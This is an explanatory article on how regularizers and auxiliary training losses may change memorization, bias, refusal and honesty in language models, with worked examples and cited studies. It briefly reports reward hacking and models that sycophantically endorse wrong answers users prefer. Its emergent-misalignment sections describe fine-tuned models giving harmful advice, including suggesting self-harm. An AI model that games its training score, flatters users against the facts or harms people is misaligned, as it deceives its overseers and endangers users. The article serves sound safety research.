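# How regularizers and auxiliary losses affect memorization, bias, refusal and honesty in AI models

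## What regularizers and auxiliary losses are, and what would count as a change in values

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A loss function scores the model's current errors as a single number, and each training step changes the weights in a direction that should lower that number. For a language model, the main loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text.

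Engineers rarely train a model on the main loss alone. They add regularizers, which steer training toward some solutions over others that fit the data about as well, and auxiliary losses, extra terms meant to give the model some further property. They usually tune these additions for stability, speed or accuracy. But the additions act on the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior, including what it repeats from its training data, how it treats different groups of people, which requests it refuses and whether it tells the truth. To find out whether the additions change that behavior, we need exact definitions of both.

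In symbols, training lowers the sum

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

where each $R_i$ is an extra term and its coefficient $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly it counts. The coefficient works as an exchange rate. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a change to the weights that lowers $R$ by one unit pays for itself as long as it raises the main loss by less than 0.1.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 language models with two auxiliary losses. One scores the model's predictions of tokens beyond the next one, with a coefficient of 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 near the end. The other is a load-balancing loss, which spreads work across the model's specialized sub-networks, with a coefficient of 0.0001. A small coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a small influence, because the losses are in different units.

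### Six training terms

The table lists the most important terms. "Activations" are the intermediate numbers a model computes for a particular input, and a "representation" is a list of activations that stands for one item, such as a sentence or an image.

| Term | Acts on | Enters training through |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Weights | The rule for updating weights |
| Dropout | Activations | The model's computation during training |
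| L1 (sparsity) penalty | Weights or activations | The loss |
| Contrastive loss | Representations | The loss |
| KL penalty | Output probabilities | The loss |
| Feature-distance penalty | Activations, relative to a reference model | The loss |

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. It began as an ordinary term in the sum above, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. With the simplest training algorithm, adding this term and shrinking the weights directly come to the same thing. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence fails for Adam, a popular algorithm that scales each weight's step by the typical size of its past gradients (a gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight). Adam rescales the penalty's pull too, so weights with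 large gradients shrink less than they should. Their remedy, AdamW, separates the two operations. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write it as

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t - \gamma_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma_t\lambda\,\theta_t$$

The learning rate $\gamma_t$ sets the size of the step, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The left-hand update changes the weights to reduce the loss, while the right-hand update removes a fraction $\gamma_t\lambda$ of each weight. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, that fraction is 0.003 percent per step, so a weight that received no gradient would lose about a quarter of its size in 10,000 steps.

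Strictly speaking, then, modern weight decay is not one of the $R_i$. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that it acts more like a limit on the size of each weight than a penalty on large weights. If AdamW computes gradients on the whole dataset and converges, then under mild conditions on the learning rate, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the original loss with no weight larger than $1/\lambda$ in magnitude. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the usual default according to Han and colleagues, the limit is 10.

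Textbooks present weight decay as a guard against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones. This reason applies less to language models, which typically see most of their data only once. In this setting, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay lowers the training loss and keeps training stable in a low-precision number format. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, also names stability and a lower final loss as its main benefits. But in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), models with a billion weights converged faster without weight decay when they passed once through 96 billion tokens. Engineers still use it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) sets it to 0.1 for both AdamW and Muon, a newer algorithm that has been displacing AdamW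 since 2025.

**Dropout** sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time they presented a training example. At test time they used all the units and halved their outgoing weights to compensate. They wanted to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units, because such combinations fit the training set but fail on other data.

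Most large language models are no longer pretrained with dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, report that dropout rates fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in models such as GPT-2, and then to no reported use in LLaMA. In their experiments, models of up to 1.4 billion weights did better without dropout when they saw the data once. The researchers still used dropout for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), where a model sees the same examples several times. Evidence about dropout's side effects is therefore more relevant to fine-tuning and older models than to the pretraining of today's largest models.

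**The L1 penalty** adds up absolute values. Its pull on a number stays equally strong as the number approaches zero, whereas the pull of a squared penalty fades, so L1 produces many exact zeros. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, applied it to the activations $h$ in a language model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights:

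$$R_{\text{L1}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{l=1}^{D}\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|h^{l}_{m,n}\right|$$

This is the average absolute activation over $D$ layers, $M$ tokens and $N$ neurons per layer. The goal was efficiency, since a computer can skip zeros. With a coefficient of 0.00002, a model of 1.5 billion weights used on average fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer and processed input about 19 percent faster. Its mean accuracy on seven reasoning and logic tasks fell from 46.4 to 46.2 percent.

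Other engineers want zeros because they make a model easier to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes an L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a finished model's activations into a few interpretable parts. This penalty affects the autoencoder but doesn't change the model. *FactorEngram* (2026), by contrast, adds an L1 term to a language model's pretraining loss, so that each short pattern of text uses only a few components of a memory module.

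**A contrastive loss** pulls the representations of matched items together and pushes those of unmatched items apart. The standard version, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In a form now common, it reads

$$R_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_j)/\tau)}$$

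Here $z$ represents an item and $z^{+}$ its match, and the sum runs over the match and all the non-matches. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. The "temperature" $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes non-matches that are similar to the item from those that are not. The loss is small when the item is much more similar to its match than to the non-matches.

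Engineers use contrastive training to learn general-purpose representations without human labels. Those representations can contain a lot of information about people. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to pick out the true continuation of a stretch of speech. A simple classifier could then use the network's representations to identify which of 251 people was speaking, with 97.4 percent accuracy. DeepSeek used contrastive training for the image-reading part of V4.1-Flash. *news-crawler-LM* (2026) uses a different kind of contrastive term, meant to reduce repetitive text by keeping the representations of different tokens in a passage from becoming too alike.

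**The KL penalty** compares the model in training with a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning. It acts on outputs, which makes it unlike the other terms, and it belongs in this list because much of the direct evidence on harmful answers and honesty concerns it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, add the term $\lambda_{\text{KL}}D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$ to the main loss. At each position in the text, the usual form of this divergence is

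$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\theta_0}(y)}$$

where $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $y$ and $p_{\theta_0}(y)$ is the reference model's probability. Suppose the reference model puts 90 percent on a token that begins a refusal and 10 percent on one that begins a compliant answer, and fine-tuning moves the split to 50–50. The penalty is about 0.51. It would be exactly the same if the two tokens were "big" and "large". Kaczér and colleagues accordingly call the term "agnostic to the type of behavior change". Engineers use it against overfitting and against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting flaws in how the score works.

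**The feature-distance penalty** makes the same comparison inside the model. Kaczér and colleagues test a version called LDIFS, whose purpose is to keep fine-tuning from erasing concepts that the model has already learned:

$$R_{\text{feat}} = \lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\rVert_2^2$$

The vector $x_\theta$ concatenates the model's activations at every fifth layer and every token position, and $x_{\theta_0}$ is the corresponding vector for the reference model. If two models gave identical answers through different internal computations, the feature distance between them would be positive even though the KL penalty would be zero.

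### Four behaviors and what they are easily confused with

*Memorization* means that a model can reproduce specific passages of its training data. A typical test gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. Liu and colleagues define *knowledge* as a relation between a subject and an object that one can elicit from a model with many paraphrases of the same question. A model that names the capital of France however the question is phrased has knowledge, though it may be unable to recite any sentence that taught it the fact. A model that completes a stranger's email signature with the right phone number, but only after the exact preceding line, has memorized the number. The difference matters because a regularizer that reduced both would appear to improve privacy on a memorization test but damage the model on a knowledge test.

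*Social bias* is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people according to group membership. Bias and overall error can move in opposite directions. For example, a classifier might err on 10 percent of cases in each of two equally large groups. If a change in training lowers the error rate to 2 percent in one group and leaves it at 10 percent in the other, overall error falls to 6 percent, but a gap of eight percentage points opens between the groups. Some tests of bias don't measure errors, such as those that check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart.

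*Refusal* means declining a request that the model could carry out, and the refusals of interest here are those of harmful requests. *Inability* can produce the same wording, and simple detection rules don't distinguish the two. To remove refusals from a set of training examples, Kaczér and colleagues filtered out replies with words such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" near the beginning. This is a reasonable way to clean data, but as a measure of refusal it would also count "I cannot open the attached file". A better test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar difficulty, because a model that fails at both lacks the ability.

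A model is *honest* when its statements match the information it has, and *accurate* when they match the facts. A model that repeats a misconception found throughout its training data is inaccurate but not dishonest. If a model answers a neutral question correctly, then endorses a wrong answer when the user seems to prefer it, the model is being dishonest, and a standard quiz would not reveal this. Honesty is the hardest of the four to measure because the tester needs independent evidence of what information the model has.

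### Intended effects, side effects and the step to "values"

An intended effect is the change that someone added the term to produce. Any other change the term causes is a side effect, which can be a change in capability or in any of the four behaviors just defined.

The side effects of auxiliary losses on capability are well documented. A load-balancing loss is meant to spread work evenly among a model's sub-networks. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that using one with a coefficient of 0.1 during fine-tuning cut the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 8.5 points compared with no balancing loss. Average performance on the fine-tuning tasks fell from 68.5 to 58.6 percent. A smaller coefficient of 0.001 lowered the IFEval score by 2.5 points but raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning,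 by 1.2.

Some side effects are silent changes, meaning they do not appear in the measures engineers use to choose the coefficient. Han and colleagues found one in capability. For a model with a billion weights and a long training run, a weight decay of 0.1 gave a better validation loss (the main loss on text held out from training) than 0.3 or 1.0, but 0.3 gave the best performance after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Anyone choosing by validation loss would have picked 0.1 and missed the difference. A change in refusal or honesty could go unnoticed in the same way.

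Whether an effect is intended or a side effect depends on why the engineer added the term. Kaczér and colleagues use the KL penalty to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful across unrelated subjects. The intended effect is fewer harmful answers, and the side effect is that the model had more difficulty learning a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behavior. If an engineer added the same penalty only to stabilize training, the change in harmful answers would be a side effect.

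Some changes are hard to classify, such as when a loss term makes a model better at following instructions in general. If the model also refuses fewer harmful requests, because those are instructions too, it would be wrong to treat this as only a change in capability, since people who ask for dangerous help now get it more often. But it would also be a stretch to say that the model has become more tolerant of harm.

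A further test can help explain the drop in refusals. The developer instructs the model to decline a certain class of harmful requests, and users then make those requests. If the model declines more reliably than before, better instruction-following probably explains most of the original drop. If it declines less reliably even with the instruction, something more specific to harm has changed. Whatever the cause, the drop is a side effect on a value-relevant behavior.

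The same confusion can make a model look better than it is. A model that has lost 8.5 points of instruction-following may carry out fewer harmful requests simply because it carries out fewer requests properly. In experiments by Han and colleagues, models with larger weight decay learned more from later fine-tuning, and one of the twelve fine-tuning tasks was safety training. If such a model is less harmful after safety training, that may be only because it learns better.

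Tests like these measure behavior, such as the share of passages reproduced, the gap between groups, the rate of refusal, and the rate of statements that contradict the model's own information. A claim about a model's "values" is an inference that some stable disposition lies behind those measurements. A change in one refusal rate is weak evidence for it. The inference is more reasonable when results on several different tests change together, when the change persists across rewording and new subject matter, and when it remains after allowing for capability. Emergent misalignment comes closer to that standard than most findings. Kaczér and colleagues recount a case in which fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code led it to suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question, which is too far from programming for coding skill to explain the change.

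## How a term that never mentions values can change behavior

Weight decay can affect a model's refusals, stereotypes and truthfulness, even though its formula refers to none of them. This is possible because training data rarely determine a model's behavior completely. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but can produce different behavior on inputs the data did not cover. A regularizer helps determine which of those settings training reaches.

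### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning unseen examples from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, $a + b = 10$ allows 5 and 5 as well as 9 and 1, so choosing a single answer requires a further rule.

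Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong behavior scores best on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and retraining would reproduce the fault. In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault would score just as well, and whether training produces that model depends on details with no obvious connection to the fault.

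To look for such cases, the researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then ran stress tests, each probing one kind of behavior, such as accuracy within each demographic group or on distorted images. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, models with equivalent held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests, and some of the differences concerned fairness. A seed contains no information about fairness, so if changing it can alter how a model treats different groups, we have no reason to assume that a regularizer can't. But we can't predict the size or direction of the change from this argument.

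### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs, using the formula $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The right answer is always $x_1$. In the training data, however, the second input is a misleading cue that always happens to equal $2x_1$. The model's prediction on every training example is therefore $(w_1 + 2w_2)\,x_1$, and any weights that satisfy

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$$

fit perfectly. The weights (1, 0) ignore the cue, while (0, 0.5) rely on it entirely. More data of the same kind would never separate them.

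A weak L2 penalty adds a small multiple of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ to the loss, enough to break ties between perfect fits but too little to favor weights that make errors. Of all the points on the line, (0.2, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares, at 0.2, compared with 1 for the weights that ignore the cue. The cue then contributes $0.4 \times 2x_1 = 0.8x_1$, or 80 percent of the prediction.

An L1 penalty is proportional to $|w_1| + |w_2|$. Because the cue is twice as large as $x_1$, each unit of weight on it contributes twice as much to the output. The perfect fit with the smallest penalty therefore puts all the weight on the cue, at (0, 0.5).

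Dropout contains no explicit penalty, but Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty it amounts to. When training drops each input with probability $\delta$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the effect in linear regression is to add

$$R_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} x_{ij}^2\, w_j^2$$

where $i$ runs over the training examples and $j$ over the inputs. This is an L2 penalty in which each weight's charge grows with the size of its input. In the example, it is proportional to $w_1^2 + 4w_2^2$. The cue no longer gains anything from being large, and at a low dropout rate the weights settle at (0.5, 0.25), with half the prediction resting on each input.

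All three models have zero error on the training data and on any held-out data from the same source. The table shows what happens when the cue reverses sign, so that $x_2 = -2x_1$ while the right answer is still $x_1$.

| Added term | Weights | Share of prediction resting on the cue | Output when the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 80% | $-0.6x_1$ |
| L1 | (0, 0.5) | 100% | $-x_1$ |
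| Dropout | (0.5, 0.25) | 50% | 0 |

Which regularizer relies least on the cue depends on the cue's size, so dropout is not inherently the safe choice, nor L1 the dangerous one. If the cue were half the size of $x_1$ instead of double, the order of the three would be reversed. L1 would give (1, 0) and ignore the cue, L2 would rest 20 percent of the prediction on it, and dropout would still rest 50 percent on it.

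Without a penalty, the optimizer still determines which solution training reaches. With the original cue, plain gradient descent starting from zero changes the two weights in proportion to their inputs, so it moves along (1, 2) and stops at (0.2, 0.4), the same point as L2. In their analysis of weight decay, D'Angelo and colleagues use a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount at each step. That algorithm would stop at (⅓, ⅓), where the cue would contribute two-thirds of the prediction.

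The example leaves out most of what makes deep networks hard to analyze. A deep network builds its own features from raw input, so nobody can list the cues in advance, and a penalty on a weight affects any one cue only indirectly. The simple formula for dropout also no longer holds. Even in a simple classifier, Wager and colleagues found that dropout does more than rescale an L2 penalty. It favors rare but informative features, since a weight is not penalized on examples where its input is zero. In a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4 percent of the time, and 1,000 useless ones, dropout correctly classified 73 percent of the examples with an active useful feature, compared with 66 percent for L2. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, likewise concluded that dropout permits a large weight more readily than L2 does if that improves the fit.

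Dropout resembles an L2 penalty even less in deeper networks. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with dropout to recognize handwritten digits and estimated the L2 penalty that best reproduced dropout's effect. That penalty explained only a small part of the effect, and networks retrained with it instead of dropout did not reach the original test performance. An engineer therefore can't predict from the comparison with L2 what dropout will do to a language model, and needs an experiment to find out. For example, a language model may be able to resolve a pronoun either from the grammar of the sentence or from a stereotype about an occupation, and researchers have tested whether dropout changes such gendered associations.

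### Evidence that the path of training matters

If a different step rule can change the answer with two weights, it might do so with billions. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, helps determine which functions training can reach out of all those the network's architecture can represent. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and different optimizers take different paths and can end in different ones. Engineers mostly compare optimizers by speed, which would be reasonable if the loss had a single lowest point that every optimizer eventually reached.

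They give two illustrations. In one, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Starting from identical weights, the network retained earlier tasks better when trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, than with AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The Shampoo network's representations also occupied fewer dimensions. In the other, an optimizer scales each weight's update by the weight's own size. Small weights hardly move, so the finished network has many weights near zero that engineers can delete with little loss of performance. According to the researchers, an ordinary penalty added to the loss can't reproduce this effect exactly.

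They describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, and neither involves behavior related to values. They also answer the objection that a model should learn everything from data, without built-in preferences. Existing systems already have such preferences because of choices engineers made, knowingly or not, so they think it's better to understand these preferences.

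In a more demanding test, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026, *Same Error, Different Function*) trained four kinds of network with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) to forecast how much S&P 500 stock prices would fluctuate the next day. Most of the resulting models were statistically tied on forecasting error. To check whether the models also made the same forecasts, the researchers retrained them in matched pairs that shared starting weights and data order and differed only in the optimizer and its tuned settings.

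In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two models' forecasts differed by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs with a single optimizer. The two models' forecasts differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, even though their errors differed in size by less than 0.7 percent. The differences also affected decisions. When the researchers built stock portfolios from the forecasts, the amount of trading varied by up to 58 percent among portfolios with comparable returns for their risk.

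This is clear evidence that models with equal error can behave differently, but it has limits as a guide to language models. Stock prices are very noisy, so models can disagree to an unusual degree without losing accuracy. Cortesi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer, so the differences can be attributed only to the whole configuration. The single exception among the 12 comparisons was the transformer trained with Adam and Muon, the combination closest to current language-model practice.

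There is some evidence from image classifiers that the choice of optimizer can affect fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that it influenced fairness more than model size or batch size did. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, models trained with SGD tended to be more accurate and have smaller accuracy gaps between groups than models trained with Adam. On Fitz17k, a set of skin images, Adam gave better accuracy and competitive fairness scores. In both cases, an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have noticed the difference and picked the better optimizer.

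### Two effects of weight decay inside a transformer

The structure of transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, gives weight decay an effect that its formula doesn't suggest. A transformer's attention layers compute scores for how much each token should draw on each other token, using the product of two weight matrices, the "key" and "query" matrices. The product of another pair of matrices determines what information passes between the tokens. Weight decay shrinks each matrix separately, but the model's behavior depends on the products.

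To see why this matters, let $w = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are single numbers, and let the penalty be $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$. For a given positive $w$, the penalty is smallest when $a = b = \sqrt{w}$, where it equals $\lambda w$. The squared penalty on the two factors therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product, which, like L1, can push small values to exactly zero.

With matrices, the quantities that go to zero are singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of a set of independent directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, and their sum is its nuclear norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$. For any two matrices,

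$$\lVert AB^\top\rVert_* \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\right)$$

and the two sides are equal when $A^\top A = B^\top B$. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that this equality holds wherever training with an L2 penalty comes to rest. Every local minimum of the L2-penalized loss is also a local minimum of a loss that penalizes the nuclear norm of the product, among matrices of the rank that the factors allow. They also proved that, for infinitely small training steps and weights that stay bounded, the gap between the two penalized losses shrinks exponentially. The pressure toward low rank therefore begins long before training finishes.

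Their analysis of a two-layer linear network gives exact numbers. If the data contain one pattern of strength 1 and another of strength 0.3, and the penalty's coefficient is 0.4, then training with two weight matrices lowers each strength by 0.4, stopping at zero. The network keeps the strong pattern at 0.6 and loses the weak one. With a single matrix, the penalty would instead divide both strengths by 1.4, leaving the strong pattern at 0.71 and the weak one at 0.21.

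These theorems concern an L2 penalty, and AdamW's weight decay behaves somewhat differently. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also trained language models of 125 million weights with AdamW, varying the decay only in the attention layers. The usual decay of 0.1 noticeably lowered the rank of the attention products compared with no decay. With decay in the feed-forward layers fixed at 0.1, perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error (lower is better), hardly changed, at 11.72 without decay in attention and 11.67 with it. They found similar drops in rank in an image model. The trained weights of the 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2 also nearly satisfy the equality condition, which suggests that the same process was at work. However, there is no version of Llama 2 trained without decay to compare it with.

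Kobayashi and colleagues call the loss of rank an "unintended side effect" of weight decay. They measured perplexity, not refusal, bias or honesty. If the linear analysis carries over, weak patterns disappear first, and these could include distinctions that matter in only a few contexts. It is unknown whether any of these distinctions affect harm or truthfulness.

Weight decay also changes how fast the model effectively learns. When weights are smaller, a step of a given size changes their direction more, just as a one-meter sidestep changes your bearing from a lamppost more if you are standing close to it. D'Angelo and colleagues found that for Adam-style training, the relevant quantity is the effective learning rate

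$$\eta_{\text{eff}} \propto \frac{\eta_t}{\lVert w_t\rVert}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lVert w_t\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so the effective rate is higher than the schedule on paper indicates.

Weight decay and learning rate can have similar effects. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers on a type of arithmetic that such models often memorize long before they learn to do it in general. Raising either the weight decay or the learning rate made the models learn the general solution sooner. An experimenter who changes weight decay and sees a change in behavior should therefore check whether a different learning rate would have done the same.

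### The case that data matter more

Many researchers would reply that these effects are small in large language models, and they have good evidence. Because language models see most of their text only once, there is little overfitting for a regularizer to prevent. In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training loss and held-out loss even without weight decay. When they trained without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to match the effective rate of the runs with decay, the loss curves matched from start to finish. On this account, weight decay in one-pass training hardly regularizes and mostly changes the effective learning rate. It also stabilizes training in low precision, where the matched runs without decay failed.

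That experiment compared the two matched models' losses, but the researchers did not check whether the models gave the same answers. The finance results show that models with matching losses can answer differently. Test errors can differ too. In the researchers' own experiments with image classifiers, which train on the same data many times, several runs ended with the same training loss and overall weight size, and so the same penalized loss, but had different test errors because their learning rates had differed.

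*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for the importance of data. The researchers plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on other datasets and downstream tasks at many points during training. The points for a given training setup fall on a smooth curve. The researchers then changed one part of the setup, retrained, and checked whether the new points fell on the same curve. Across more than 6,000 saved models, changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing optimizer settings, including weight decay, had a negligible effect.

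In their experiments, a Llama-type model trained on educational web pages had a loss of 2.24 on the correct answers to MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 5.33 for the same architecture trained on a general web crawl. A Mamba model, which processes text very differently, had a loss of 2.14 when trained on the educational pages. Changing the whole architecture had little effect here, so a small change to weight decay seems unlikely to have a larger one.

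But Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied a narrow range of regularization, comparing weight decays of 0.1 and 0.033 but not zero. They trained their own models at about 420 million weights, with standard losses and no extra terms. Their downstream measure was the loss on correct answers to multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, which doesn't test memorization, bias, refusal or honesty. They leave open whether architectures with matching losses also behave alike.

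The two-feature example helps to locate the disagreement. It assumed that the cue never fails in training, which is unrealistic for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Suppose instead that the cue reverses in a small fraction $q$ of the training examples, and that the L2 penalty is $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, with $\lambda$ also small. If the main loss is the average squared error and $x_1^2$ averages 1, the share of the prediction resting on the cue is approximately

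$$\frac{4\lambda}{5\lambda + 16q}$$

This gives the original 80 percent when $q = 0$. The share is still 61 percent when exceptions are a tenth of the coefficient, but it falls to about 2 percent when they are ten times the coefficient, at which point the data effectively determine the outcome. Both sides can therefore be right about different behaviors. Data should dominate where the training set has many examples that distinguish good behavior from bad. A regularizer has more influence where such examples are rare, and an average over common tasks would reveal little about those cases.

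*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposing view on a value-relevant behavior. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They tried several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise and lower the rate, to look for a solution that had learned the advice equally well but was less harmful on other subjects. They found none. Some runs seemed better aligned than runs with higher training loss, but the differences shrank as the researchers collected more answers, as one would expect if they were mostly chance. Harm on other subjects depended mainly on how well the model had learned the harmful data.

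This is direct evidence against the idea that every change to the training procedure will noticeably alter a model's behavior, but it covers only learning-rate schedules on one dataset, not weight decay, dropout or a penalty for drifting from the original model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a generally harmful solution more easily than one that is harmful only in the narrow domain. If every schedule shares that tendency, switching between schedules won't remove it. A term that penalizes the general solution might, which is the reasoning behind the KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested. For weight decay, the experiments by Han and colleagues are more relevant because they include safety training.

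## Memorization of training data

A language model that has memorized a passage can reproduce it for anyone who supplies the right opening. Doing so breaches privacy if the passage contains someone's phone number, and may infringe copyright if the passage is a song. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich regional court found the music generator Suno liable on several grounds, including "reproduction through memorisation in the model". The ruling contradicts a UK court's decision in a case brought by the Getty picture agency.

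Memorization can also distort measurements of other behaviors. If test questions leak into the training data (contamination), a model can score well by recalling the answers. *Hubble* (2025) planted test questions in the training data of some of its models. On three tests, even one appearance of a question raised scores. These models mostly did no better on unseen questions from the same tests, and on one test they did worse. A published test of bias, refusal or honesty could leak in the same way and make a model look better behaved than it is.

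### How researchers measure it

The most direct test is verbatim completion, in which the model has to continue a training passage from its opening. The opening and the continuation are commonly 50 tokens each (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). The test is fragile because one wrong token counts as a failure. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues rechecked sequences from a published list of memorized text, and 10 to 20 percent failed, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and software (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026).

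A more sensitive method is to plant a random string, called a canary, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and compared its probability with that of the same sentence containing every other nine-digit number. If there are $|\mathcal{R}|$ possible strings and the model ranks the planted one at position $r$, then

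$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 r$$

With a billion possible numbers, exposure can reach about 30. A number the model has not memorized would typically rank near the middle and have an exposure of about 1. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit. Exposure can also detect partial memorization in a model that never outputs the secret, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to language model fine-tuning. However, random strings are unusual text, and *Memorization Sinks* (2025) cautions that they may not represent how models memorize ordinary documents.

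The easiest measure of memorization to compute is the gap between a model's training loss and its validation loss. Han and colleagues found that this gap shrinks steadily as weight decay increases. But the gap is an average over the whole dataset, and a phone number is a handful of tokens among billions, so a small gap is weak evidence that the model has not memorized a particular secret.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to memorization. Carlini and colleagues trained two versions of a language model to nearly identical accuracy with different training settings. One memorized a canary strongly enough for the researchers to extract it after it had occurred nine times in the training data, while the other memorized it much less. An engineer choosing between the settings by accuracy would have missed this difference.

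### Weight decay and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on weight decay in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They planted questions from seven multiple-choice tests in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion weights, repeating each one 4 to 144 times. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison.

One "Chinchilla" of training is about 20 training tokens per weight, the amount a rule of thumb calls for. After one Chinchilla, the largest model correctly answered 52 percent of the questions that were not in its training data, 68 percent of those that had appeared there four times and 95 percent of those that had appeared 144 times.

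Further training on new text erased this advantage. In one experiment, a model with 124 million weights saw the planted questions during its second Chinchilla unit. After five more units, or about 12.5 billion tokens, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. When the researchers cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, forgetting leveled off before it was complete.

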